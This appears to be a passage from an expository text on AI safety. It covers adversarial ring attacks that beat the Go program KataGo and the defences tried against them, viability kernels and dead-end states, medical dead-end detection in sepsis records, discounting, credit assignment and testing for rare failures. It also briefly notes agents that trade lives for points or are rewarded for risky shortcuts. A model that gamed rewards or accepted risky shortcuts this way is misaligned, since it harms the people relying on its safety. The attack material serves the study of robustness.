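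In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this contest and tested two other defences. The table shows results for ring attacks only. Its last column compares the computing used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the computing used to train the network.

| Network | Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's wins (%) | Adversary's share of computing (%) |
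|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97 | 10 |
| June 2022 | None | 10 million | 72 | 10 |
| May 2023 | Ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47 | 13 |
| December 2023 | Ring positions in training | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| December 2023 | Ring positions in training | 65,536 | 27 | 13 |
| May 2024 | Ring positions in training | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| May 2024 | Ring positions in training | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
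| January 2024 | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59 | 26 |
| January 2024 | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| January 2024 | Different network design | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

Training on known traps protected KataGo against those traps. In February 2024, Wu added training positions from the adversary that had beaten the December network in 65% of games. Against the May network, that adversary won only 3%. But the researchers then trained another adversary, which made KataGo form a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. This newer adversary was stronger at that setting, winning 35% of games against the December network, compared with 27% for the earlier one. The increase from 27% to 56% therefore doesn't mean that KataGo had become twice as vulnerable.

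Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that didn't use a ring. The adversary set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then needed to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position blocked the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. The attack won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits but was less effective against deeper search. After Wu added examples to the training data, the attack won none of 200 games against the May network.

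The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, a copy of KataGo trained partly against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved copy. The final copy could beat all the earlier adversaries with a modest amount of search, but it lost 59% of games to the last one at 4,096 visits. A separate adversary, trained with 5% of the computing used to train the copy, won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096, so the defence made attacks trained with little computing much less effective against deeper search. The defence also weakened ordinary play, as the undefended 2022 network beat the final copy in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

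The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and so might learn a rule that is too local for large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, but a ring attack still won 78% of games against it when it searched twice as much. This suggests that convolution was not the main cause of the weakness. It does not show that the attack takes little computing, because the adversary had used over four times as much as this network. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that evaluate positions as it does, but they did not test this.

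People can easily defend against all these attacks. Against the ring attacks that Tseng and colleagues illustrate, an amateur can usually capture the stones inside the ring in time. KataGo handles ordinary races well, but Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, says that this skill does not carry over well enough to rings. Rings can differ in size, liberties and what lies inside them, so training on some kinds leaves many others for a new adversary to find.

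### Newer networks

These results are from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo has improved since then. The update log on KataGo's training site lists a larger network in May 2024 and a "very strong large model" in April 2026, but no test against ring attacks up to that entry. *Transformers are here*, an undated notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says KataGo now has a transformer network too. The company reports stronger play with "fewer misreads in complicated fights" but gives no results for rings. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with. None of these sources gives a win rate for a newly trained adversary against the current networks.

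### Does an opponent searching for weaknesses tell us about ordinary use?

A win rate of 97% for the adversary does not mean that KataGo loses 97% of its ordinary games. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before them. The chance of losing a game to the trap is

$$P(\text{surrounded ring}) \times P(\text{KataGo fails to save it} \mid \text{surrounded ring})$$

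In normal play the first factor is tiny. The adversary makes it large and learns to build the rings that KataGo handles worst, so the second factor might also be smaller for rings that arise by chance.

The objection is stronger for a car on a public road, where usually nobody is trying to cause a crash, than for Go, where every opponent is trying to win and a strong human can now use the trap without a computer. But the first factor can also grow without an opponent, for instance when a car moves to a new town. And even a situation that comes up once in a million trips will come up about ten times in ten million.

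## States from which harm can no longer be avoided

KataGo's ring was already lost many moves before White captured it. Similarly, a car's crash into a wall becomes unavoidable before the car reaches the wall, and a single formula gives the last point at which the driver can still stop in time.

### A car 40 metres from a wall

A car travelling at speed $v$ that can brake at rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) and 8 m/s², that is 56.25 m. Suppose the car is still doing 30 m/s when it is 40 m from a wall that blocks the whole road. It has hit nothing yet. But even if the driver brakes as hard as possible from this point, the car reaches the wall at

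$$\sqrt{30^2 - 2\times 8\times 40} = \sqrt{260} \approx 16\ \text{m/s}$$

which is almost 60 km/h.

A learned policy now drives the car and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. A check rejects any action that would cause a collision within those 0.1 seconds. At 30 m/s the car moves 3 m in that time, so the check lets the policy keep its speed until the car is about 3 m from the wall. Full braking from there reduces the impact speed only to 29.2 m/s. The car could last have stopped in time about 1.8 seconds earlier. Since then the check has allowed about 18 actions, because none of them caused a collision within its own 0.1 seconds.

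A longer lookahead would help, but the length needed depends on the speed. To reject "keep speed" in time, the check must cover about the next two seconds at 30 m/s and nearly four at 60 m/s.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also uses a braking car to divide states into three groups. The failure set contains the states in which the harm has happened, here those in which the car has hit the wall. The dead ends are the states from which every course of action leads to the failure set. For a car at speed $v$ with maximum braking deceleration $b$ and the wall at distance $d$, these are the states with $0 < d < v^2/2b$. All other states form the viable set, or viability kernel, from which at least one course of action avoids failure indefinitely.

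The division depends on what the car can do, regardless of who is driving. Starting 80 m away, a driver who never brakes harder than 4 m/s² would hit the wall at 16 m/s, although harder braking would stop the car almost 24 m short of the wall. That state is viable, but this driver can't avoid the crash, just as the cloned Mario could not make the one jump that would have freed him.

Steering errors can cause the problem as well as braking errors. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, describes a car whose steering fails to match the bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the track, but it may already be unable to stay there.

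### Removing states until nothing changes

Few systems have a formula as simple as the braking distance. A more general method finds the dead ends by elimination. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, write it as

$$K_0 = K, \qquad K_{n+1} = \{x \in K_n : F(x)\cap K_n \neq \emptyset\}$$

Here $K$ is the set of states that are not failures, and $F(x)$ is the set of states reachable from $x$ in one step. Each round removes the states from which every action leads out of the remaining set. The procedure stops when a round removes nothing. Each remaining state then has an action that leads to a remaining state, so an agent that keeps choosing such actions never fails.

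In a small example of the procedure, a car drives toward a wall on a road divided into cells. A state consists of the number of free cells in front of the car, from 0 to 7, and the car's speed in cells per step, from 0 to 4. At each step the car keeps its speed or changes it by one, then moves forward at the new speed. It crashes if the new speed is greater than the number of free cells. The table shows the round in which the procedure removes each state, with V for the states that remain.

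| Speed | 0 free | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | V | V | V | V | V | V | V | V |
| 1 | V | V | V | V | V | V | V | V |
| 2 | 1 | V | V | V | V | V | V | V |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | V | V | V | V | V |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | V | V |

Ten of the 40 states are dead ends. The procedure removes six of them in the first round because every action from them causes a crash at the next step. The last one it removes is speed 4 with five free cells. From there the car brakes to 3, which leaves two free cells, then to 2, which leaves none, and then to 1, which takes it into the wall at the third step. The number in the table for this state is three. For every dead end, the number is the step at which the car crashes if it brakes as hard as it can.

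If the procedure stops early, the remaining set is too large. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) calls the set left after $k$ rounds the viability kernel until time $k$. It contains the states from which the agent can avoid failure for $k$ steps, some of which may be dead ends. In the grid, the set left after one round still includes four dead ends.

### An action is safe only if its successor is viable

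At speed 4 with six free cells, the car can still stop, but only if it brakes now. Braking leads to speed 3 with three free cells, which is viable. If the car keeps its speed, it uses four cells and ends up at speed 4 with two free cells, where it can no longer avoid a collision. A check for collisions at the next step would still pass this action, because the car hits nothing during that step.

The rule is therefore to allow an action only if it leads to a state in the viable set. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) shows that this rule is necessary and sufficient. It is necessary because any other action leads to a state from which failure follows within a finite time, whatever the agent does. It is sufficient because every viable state has at least one action that leads to another viable state, so an agent that follows the rule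 always has a permitted action.

At 30 m/s, the car travels 3 m if it keeps its speed for 0.1 seconds, and then needs another 56.25 m to stop. The rule therefore forbids "keep speed" from 59.25 m away, whereas the collision check forbade it only from 3 m away. Once the viable set is known, applying the rule takes only a one-step prediction, because the set already accounts for everything that could happen later.

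The elimination can also work on pairs of states and actions. The algorithm in *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) removes pairs that lead outside the current set of states, then removes states that have no pairs left, and repeats. This leaves a list of permitted actions for each remaining state. Safety filters apply this kind of rule to a learned policy while it runs.

### Boxes that cannot be pulled

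In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, and to push one away from a wall, the player would have to stand where the wall is. A box in a corner has walls on two adjacent sides, so it can never move again. Unless the corner is a marked square, the puzzle is lost, but the player can keep walking and pushing other boxes for hundreds of moves.

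Some dead ends in Sokoban depend on more than one box. A single box against a long wall can still slide along it. If two boxes are side by side against the wall, neither can slide, because each blocks either the square where the player would stand to push the other or the square the other would move into. A program that checked each box separately would miss this dead end.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes a small test environment in which, as in Sokoban, the agent can push a box but not pull it. The box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. It can push the box down, or take a longer route that pushes the box to the right, where the agent can later push it back. The reward does not depend on where the box ends up. A separate score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 5 points if the box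 ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner.

Pushing the box down earns more reward because the route is shorter. Leike and colleagues tested two standard reinforcement learners on this environment and several others with hidden scores. The learners became good at earning the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden scores. Leike and colleagues expected this because neither algorithm had a way to handle a penalty it could not observe.

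Whether a state is a dead end depends on what the failure set contains. A box in a corner prevents the player from winning in Sokoban, but in the gridworld the agent can still reach its goal, and only whoever wanted the box back is worse off. If the failure set contains only "the agent does not reach the goal", the agent is allowed to push the box into the corner. If it also contains "the box is not back in its place by evening", pushing the box into the corner in the morning already makes failure unavoidable. The elimination procedure can't determine which outcomes are harmful, so someone has to specify them before it starts.

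Leike and colleagues discuss ways to discourage harm without listing every harm. One is to penalise an agent for any difference between the world and how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. But such an agent might try to undo its work after reaching the goal. Another is to penalise the agent for making the starting state harder to return to, which would protect the box but also discourage useful changes that are meant to be permanent.

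### When the road or an opponent can interfere

So far, each action has had one known result. On a real road, a gust of wind or a patch of ice can alter it. Liniger and Lygeros therefore describe a stricter version of the elimination, which keeps a state only if the agent has an answer to every possible disturbance $w$:

$$K_{n+1} = \{x \in K_n : \text{for every } w,\ G(x,w)\cap K_n \neq \emptyset\}$$

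$G(x,w)$ contains the states the agent can reach from $x$ when the disturbance is $w$. The set that remains is the discriminating kernel.

If the road on the small grid is icy, the car may slide one cell further than its speed whenever it moves. Stopping from speed 3 then needs five free cells instead of three, because the car moves twice before it stops and may slide both times. Stopping from speed 4 needs nine instead of six. The number of viable states falls from 30 to 25, and the car can no longer drive safely at speed 4 anywhere on the grid.

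The procedure removes the five states because the agent can't guarantee that the car will stop. They aren't strictly dead ends, since the car can still stop if it happens not to slide. Similarly, a player in a lost Go position can still win if the opponent makes a mistake.

Whether a state is viable also depends on whether the agent knows the disturbance before it acts. For example, a lorry may be coming towards the car in either the left lane or the right. If the driver can see which lane it is in and still has time to take the other, the state is viable. If the driver has to choose a lane before seeing the lorry, neither lane is certain to be safe. The discriminating kernel assumes that the agent knows the current disturbance when it acts. Liniger and Lygeros mention a related set, the leadership kernel, for cases in which it does not.

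The blind bend is a problem of this second kind, because the driver has to choose a speed before seeing the road beyond. If the driver can see 40 m ahead and an obstacle could be standing just out of sight, the car must be able to stop within 40 m. With braking at 8 m/s², its speed can be at most about 25 m/s, and less if the obstacle could be moving towards it. Any driver in the recordings who went faster was in a viable state only because the road happened to be clear.

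### A race track with 65 million grid points

Liniger and Lygeros calculated these sets for miniature race cars, about 10 cm long, on a track 37 cm wide. Their earlier planner generated many short paths, discarded those that left the track and chose the remaining one that made the most progress. That path often ended in a state from which the planner could not find a way to stay on the track.

A full model of the car has six state variables. Liniger and Lygeros reduced them to four to make the calculation feasible: two for position, one for heading, and one that picks a velocity from a fixed list. Their coarser grid had about 65 million points and the finer one 157 million. Only about 35% of the points on the track were viable. At the other 65%, the car was still on the track but, in this model, was certain to leave it.

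The 65% figure gives equal weight to every combination of position, heading and velocity, including ones a sensible driver would avoid, such as heading straight for the barrier at full speed. It therefore doesn't measure how much of its time a race car spends in states it can't recover from. And because the model allows only the velocities on its list, a real car might be able to recover from some of the model's dead ends.

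A grid can also cause the opposite error. Suppose a program stores distances to the nearest 5 m. It then records a car 38 m from a wall, travelling at 25 m/s, as 40 m away. The car needs 39.1 m to stop, so the program treats its state as viable, but the car hits the wall at about 4 m/s. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that the standard calculation on a finite grid can classify unsafe states as safe in this way.

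Liniger and Lygeros account for the rounding error by adding an imaginary opponent to the elimination, which may shift the car after each action by as much as rounding could have misplaced it. If a grid point remains after this elimination, the car has a safe action from every state near that point. The resulting viable set is smaller than that of the ordinary calculation, especially on a coarse grid, but approaches it as the grid becomes finer.

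In simulation, a planner restricted to viable states averaged 8.4 to 8.6 seconds per lap over about 23 laps, depending on the version, compared with 8.8 seconds for the unrestricted planner. It was outside the track limits for at most six of 10,000 time steps, compared with ten for the unrestricted planner.

The amount of computing required limits this method. The ordinary calculation on the coarse grid took about five hours, and the version with the imaginary opponent on the fine grid took four and a half days. With 100 values for each variable, a grid has a hundred million points for four variables and a trillion for six. For a policy whose input is a camera image with thousands of pixels, nobody can list the states, let alone eliminate them one by one.

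### Dead ends when outcomes are random

In many tasks, chance affects the outcome and nobody knows the rules that govern it. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) defines dead ends for such tasks. A state is a dead end if every trajectory from it reaches an undesired terminal state with probability 1, after a finite but possibly random number of steps. Fatemi and colleagues assume that the agent receives a signal when it enters the undesired terminal state, but not when it enters a dead end, which may happen much earlier. This is one reason learners have trouble finding dead ends.

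With chance involved, a state can also be neither a dead end nor safe. A patient may have a 30% chance of dying even with the best possible care. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, measure this risk with a specially designed reward. The agent receives −1 if the run ends badly and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The best achievable return after action $a$ in state $s$, written $Q^*_D(s,a)$, is then minus the lowest possible probability of a bad end. It has three parts:

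$$-Q^*_D(s,a) = P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) + M_D(s,a)$$

$P_D$ is the probability that the next state is a dead end, and $F_D$ is the probability that the run ends badly immediately. $M_D$ is the probability that the agent avoids both but the run still ends badly later, despite the best possible choices.

For example, a treatment might lead to a dead end with probability 0.3 and to immediate death with probability 0.1. Otherwise, it leaves the patient in a state in which one in five patients dies even with the best care. The lowest possible risk of death after this treatment is $0.3 + 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.52$. A state is a dead end exactly when the lowest possible risk is 1 for every available action.

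The rule for choosing actions also has to change, since a rule against every action that might lead to a dead end could leave none to choose from. Fatemi and colleagues instead limit how often a policy may choose each action:

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q^*_D(s,a)$$

In the example, the policy may choose the treatment at most 48% of the time. It may never choose an action that is certain to lead to a dead end. The rule is weaker than the one for the car, because it still allows some dangerous actions some of the time. It can also be impossible to satisfy. If there are only two actions and each carries a risk of at least 90%, the policy may choose each one at most 10% of the time, but it has to choose one of them every time.

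### Intensive-care records

Fatemi and colleagues then looked for dead ends in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients, of whom 1,881 died. The records divide each stay into four-hour steps, with 44 measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. Each action combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for 25 possible actions.

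They trained three neural networks on three quarters of the patients. The first condensed each patient's history into a state. The second estimated $Q^*_D$ for each of the 25 treatments, and the third estimated the highest achievable probability of recovery. A state received a red flag if the median estimates over all treatments were at least 25% for the risk of death and at most 75% for the chance of recovery. The limits for a yellow flag were 15% and 85%. The table shows the percentage of test patients with each flag at various times before the end of their records.

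| Hours before the end | Red, died | Yellow, died | Red, survived | Yellow, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 48 | 2.7 | 9.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 14.7 | 17.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 17.8 | 15.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 17.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Red flags were rare among survivors, and among patients who died they became more common as death approached. Red flags lasting more than eight hours separated the groups more clearly, occurring in about a third of the patients who died and 0.5% of survivors. But four hours before death, 60% of the patients who died had no flag at all.

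The networks therefore found a pattern associated with death, but this doesn't establish that they found dead ends. A red flag requires an estimated risk of only 25%, whereas a dead end has a risk of 100%. Fatemi and colleagues examined 151 test patients with enough data before and after their first flag of either colour. Of these, 77 survived, so for them the first flag was a warning and did not mark a dead end.

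The estimates turned downwards four to eight hours before that first flag, while doses of fluid and vasopressors rose steeply. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have contributed to the decline. Doctors could also have raised the doses because they saw that the patient was getting worse. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the two groups had no inherent difference, because their estimates and organ failure scores were similar before this point. That conclusion is too strong, because lining up patients at the moment their estimates crossed a threshold itself makes the estimates similar, and the patients could still have differed in ways that the records don't show.

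The same doubt applies to the claim that 12% of the treatments given to patients who later died had reduced their chances of survival, because nobody can go back and give those patients a different dose. The networks flagged that share of treatments 24 hours before the end of the record, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%.

"Whatever the treatment" also covers only the doses of fluids and vasopressors that the networks compared. Surgery or a different antibiotic might still have saved a patient for whom all 25 dose combinations looked hopeless. Some records end because doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. These count as deaths in the data, so a state may look like a dead end partly because the people involved already believed it was one.

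The accuracy figures may also be somewhat optimistic, because Fatemi and colleagues set the thresholds after looking at results for test patients. They had not tried the method on data from another hospital or asked clinicians to review its advice. They warn that nobody should use the method alone to withhold treatment, and that even a red flag does not mark a dead end in the mathematical sense.

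Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the earlier method underestimates risk because it uses only an average. Their method estimates a range of outcomes for each treatment and averages only the worst part of that range. Suppose that nine of ten equally likely estimates put the risk at 10% and the tenth puts it at 80%. The overall average is 17%, below the red-flag threshold, but the average of the worst tenth is 80%. On the sepsis data, Killian and colleagues report warnings 10 hours earlier on average and a 20% increase in detection.

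Some of that gain follows from arithmetic. The average of the worst outcomes can never be better than the average of all outcomes, so with the same estimates and threshold, the new method must raise flags at least as early as the old one. Earlier warnings are useful only if false alarms stay rare. The new method also learns from past decisions, and Killian and colleagues point out that such decisions often depend on factors missing from the data, such as a patient's lifestyle or insurance.

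## Why learning and testing miss distant harm

An agent that knew the viable set could avoid every dead end by looking one step ahead, but few agents know it. A reinforcement learner has to infer from its rewards which actions lead to harm, and its testers have to estimate from a limited number of runs how often it will fail. Both tasks are harder when harm is rare or comes long after the action that made it unavoidable.

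### A penalty 500 steps away

Suppose that an action earns a reward of 1 immediately and leads to a penalty of 100 after 500 steps. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the weight of the penalty at the moment of choice is

$$100\times 0.99^{500}\approx 0.66$$

The discounted penalty is less than the reward, so the best policy takes the action. With a discount factor of 0.999, the penalty counts for about 61, and the best policy avoids the action. More training would not help in the first case, because the agent is already maximising its return.

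The discount applies per step, so its effect in real time depends on how often the agent acts. A car that chooses ten actions a second reaches the penalty after 50 seconds. If its engineers doubled the rate and kept the discount factor at 0.99, those 50 seconds would contain 1,000 steps and the penalty would weigh only 0.004.

Discounting can even make an endless cost appear lower than a finite one. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with a goal five steps away. The steps towards it cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying put costs 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying put has a total discounted cost of 10 and going to the goal has one of 11.4, so the best policy never moves. With a factor of 0.99, the totals are 100 and 14.6, so the best policy goes to the goal.

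Engineers still have good reasons to discount, because discounting keeps endless sums finite and helps repeated updates of a value estimate converge. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) can avoid discounting by working back from a fixed final step, but harm after that step then has no weight. Long runs without discounting can also be hard to learn from. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) reports that one undiscounted method reduced a language model's score on a simulated shopping task from 0.327 to zero within 80 training steps. The paper attributes this to random variation in the returns, though one method's failure is weak evidence about undiscounted learning in general.

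A larger penalty can offset the discount. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large it has to be. In their set-up, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives $-C$ at every later step. Suppose that all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that harm follows at most $H$ steps after an unsafe action. That action then earns at most 1 per step for $H$ steps and $-C$ from then on. Its return must be lower than zero, the least that a safe agent can earn:

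$$\frac{1-\gamma^H-C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}<0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C>\frac{1}{\gamma^H}-1$$

| Steps until harm | Weight of a penalty of 100, $\gamma=0.99$ | The same, $\gamma=0.999$ | Sufficient $C$, $\gamma=0.99$ | Sufficient $C$, $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 99 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 37 | 90 | 1.7 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.66 | 61 | 151 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 37 | 23,163 | 1.7 |

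*Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that some finite penalty is always enough to make the best policy avoid failure wherever it can. But engineers need to know $H$ to calculate that penalty from this formula, and without $H$ they can only guess. Thomas and colleagues assume that harm follows fairly soon. In their experiments, simulated robots had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, touching the ground with their heads. The agent looked ten steps ahead, over which a factor of 0.99 makes little difference, and it had far fewer accidents than agents trained with several other methods.

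In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) reduce the credit for rewards that come after a violation, as if the run might have ended there, instead of counting violations against a budget. A violation is therefore penalized more when the agent has more future reward to lose, but discounting still shrinks the penalty when the violation is far off. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, all the reward after a violation is worth at most 100 at the time of the violation, and at most 0.66 when valued 500 steps earlier.

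Some agents estimate danger separately from reward, using a network called a safety critic. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use to find dead ends, a failure counts as 1 and a viable state has a value of exactly zero. A dead end at most $H$ steps from failure has a value of at least $\gamma^{H-1}$, so they set the alarm at $\gamma^H$. With a factor of 0.99, this is 0.90 for a delay of ten steps but 0.0066 for 500. If the critic were exact, any value above zero would be a warning. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for reaching a safe set when outcomes are deterministic, where discounting shrinks the value of success but never to zero. But if a critic's estimates can be wrong by 0.01, a value of 0.0066 is not a reliable warning.

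*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) suggests keeping two estimates of risk. The agent learns from the discounted one, while the undiscounted one shows whether the risk has exceeded its limit.

### Carrying a warning back to the deciding action

Even without discounting, a learner has to work out which of its actions led to the harm, which is known as the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes Marvin Minsky's 1961 observation that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions".

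The simplest solution gives every action in a run the same credit or blame. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) points out that this reinforces useless actions in successful runs and suppresses useful ones in failed runs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes a further problem for safety. An agent may take needless risks and still complete its task, and ordinary measures of success won't penalise it for those risks. If a shortcut causes an accident once in 1,000 runs, the agent is rewarded for taking it in the other 999.

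Value estimates can assign blame more precisely. Let $Q_C(s,a)$ be the estimated future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, with immediate cost $c$ and next state $s'$, a common method updates the estimate as follows:

$$Q_C(s,a)\leftarrow Q_C(s,a)+\alpha\big[c+\gamma\min_{a'}Q_C(s',a')-Q_C(s,a)\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. An accident first raises the estimate for the state just before it. The next time the agent enters that state from an earlier one, the earlier state's estimate rises too, and so on back along the path.

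This can take many accidents. Suppose a car always follows the same path and crashes 500 steps after the deciding action, all estimates start at zero, and there is no discounting. If each update replaces the old estimate ($\alpha=1$), the crash's effect moves back one step per run and reaches the deciding action at the 500th crash. With $\alpha=0.1$, that action's estimate takes about 5,000 crashes to get halfway to its correct value. Updating each recorded run in reverse order would speed this up, but each estimate would still inherit the errors of the one after it.

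Those errors tend to make danger look smaller than it is. Suppose two actions would each lead to 10 units of harm, and each estimate is wrong by 2, equally often in either direction. The lower of the two estimates is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9. The update uses the lower estimate to calculate the value of the preceding state, so that value is too low on average, even though the original errors average zero.

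*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines this bias in two standard methods for learning under safety limits. The methods' cost estimates were consistently lower than the average costs over 1,000 actual runs, so an action with a high reward and a high risk could look safe.

Their remedy stores states in which the agent incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. This significantly reduced violations while keeping rewards comparable to those of other methods. But the similarity measure falls quickly with distance, and a state 500 steps before an accident may not resemble the accident at all. The agent still has to learn the danger of such states through the ordinary updates, which pass cost estimates back from later states to earlier ones.

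*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also identifies compounding estimation errors as a fundamental limit of existing safe methods on long tasks. Its method divides a task into intermediate goals and uses a learned model of the environment to predict what will happen on the way to each one. Errors build up less over these shorter predictions. Thomas and colleagues limit the length of their predictions for the same reason.

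A more direct approach is to find the step where a run became irreversible and penalise that step. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) does this with a binary search, which works because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. The search gets a label for the middle state of the run, discards the half that cannot contain the transition, and repeats. A run of 500 steps needs about nine labels. The agent then receives a penalty at the transition itself, so the learning signal no longer has to propagate back from the accident. However, the method requires someone who can tell whether a given state is irreversible.

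### When a safe agent stops seeing accidents

An agent that has learned to avoid accidents may later forget how. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) studies this in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the return from each available action and learn from stored experience. As the agent improves, it has fewer accidents to store. If it stores only the last million steps, then after a million steps without an accident it has none left to learn from.

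Keeping all past experience only delays the problem. Ten accidents in the first 10,000 steps make up 0.1% of the data, but only 0.0001% after ten million steps. Training keeps adjusting the network to fit common states, which also changes its estimates for dangerous states because all states share the same parameters. The policy can then drift back towards actions that caused accidents.

Lipton and colleagues designed a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show this. A player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, and each turn the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise. The reward equals the position, so staying high on the hill is best, but the game ends if the player goes over either edge. A good policy moves the player right when the position is below some threshold and left when it is above.

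The DQN quickly learned to do this. With further training, it collapsed into always moving right, which takes a player from the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 turns. In Cart-Pole, a standard test in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, a DQN also kept having accidents at a constant rate.

The proposed remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability $F(s)$ of a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the states within this radius go into a permanent store of danger states, and the earlier ones go into a store of safe states. The fear network trains on equal numbers from both stores, so danger states remain half of its data however rare catastrophes become. DQN training then subtracts $\lambda F(s')$ from the value of an action leading to state $s'$, where $\lambda$ sets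 the strength of the penalty.

With a fear radius of five steps, every agent in Adventure Seeker stopped falling off within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, with the same radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others had many accidents. In the bad runs, the fear network gave a warning only in the last five moves before an accident, when it was too late to save the pole. A radius of 20 worked much better. The states labelled as dangerous have to include some from which the agent can still escape, and for the car approaching the wall, a radius of five steps would label only states where a crash is already unavoidable.

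Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the ordinary DQN its stored catastrophes more often, but this did not help. Intrinsic fear increased rewards in three Atari games, but in one of them, Seaquest, the rate of lost lives stayed about the same. They suggest that the agent may have found it worthwhile to trade lives for points.

They also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in danger states, an accurate fear network lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. With $\lambda=40$, as in Adventure Seeker, and $\epsilon=0.001$, this limit is 0.04. But if the best policy spends a fortieth of its time in those states, as a racing driver might, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because the average reward can't fall by more than 1 anyway.

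Intrinsic fear still requires catastrophes to learn from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that in some applications a violation is unacceptable even during training. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues instead gave an agent a few example image sequences of danger in advance (*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, 2025). The agent received a fear signal when its own recent images resembled those examples. It learned to avoid fatal states in a simulated pavement environment where death gave no feedback. This result comes from one task, and someone had to know which dangers to show the agent.

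Gao and colleagues' method has a different weakness, which is that its memory may supply few new examples of unsafe states once the policy has become safe. This is because the memory stores unsafe states from the previous version of the policy, to match what the agent currently does.

### What ten thousand clean runs show

Suppose a policy fails in one run in 10,000. The chance that 10,000 independent test runs contain no failure is

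$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.37$$

More than a third of tests of this size would therefore show no failures, even though the policy would fail about 100 times in a million runs.

To find out what a perfect record does show, take the failure rate $p$ at which $n$ clean runs would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

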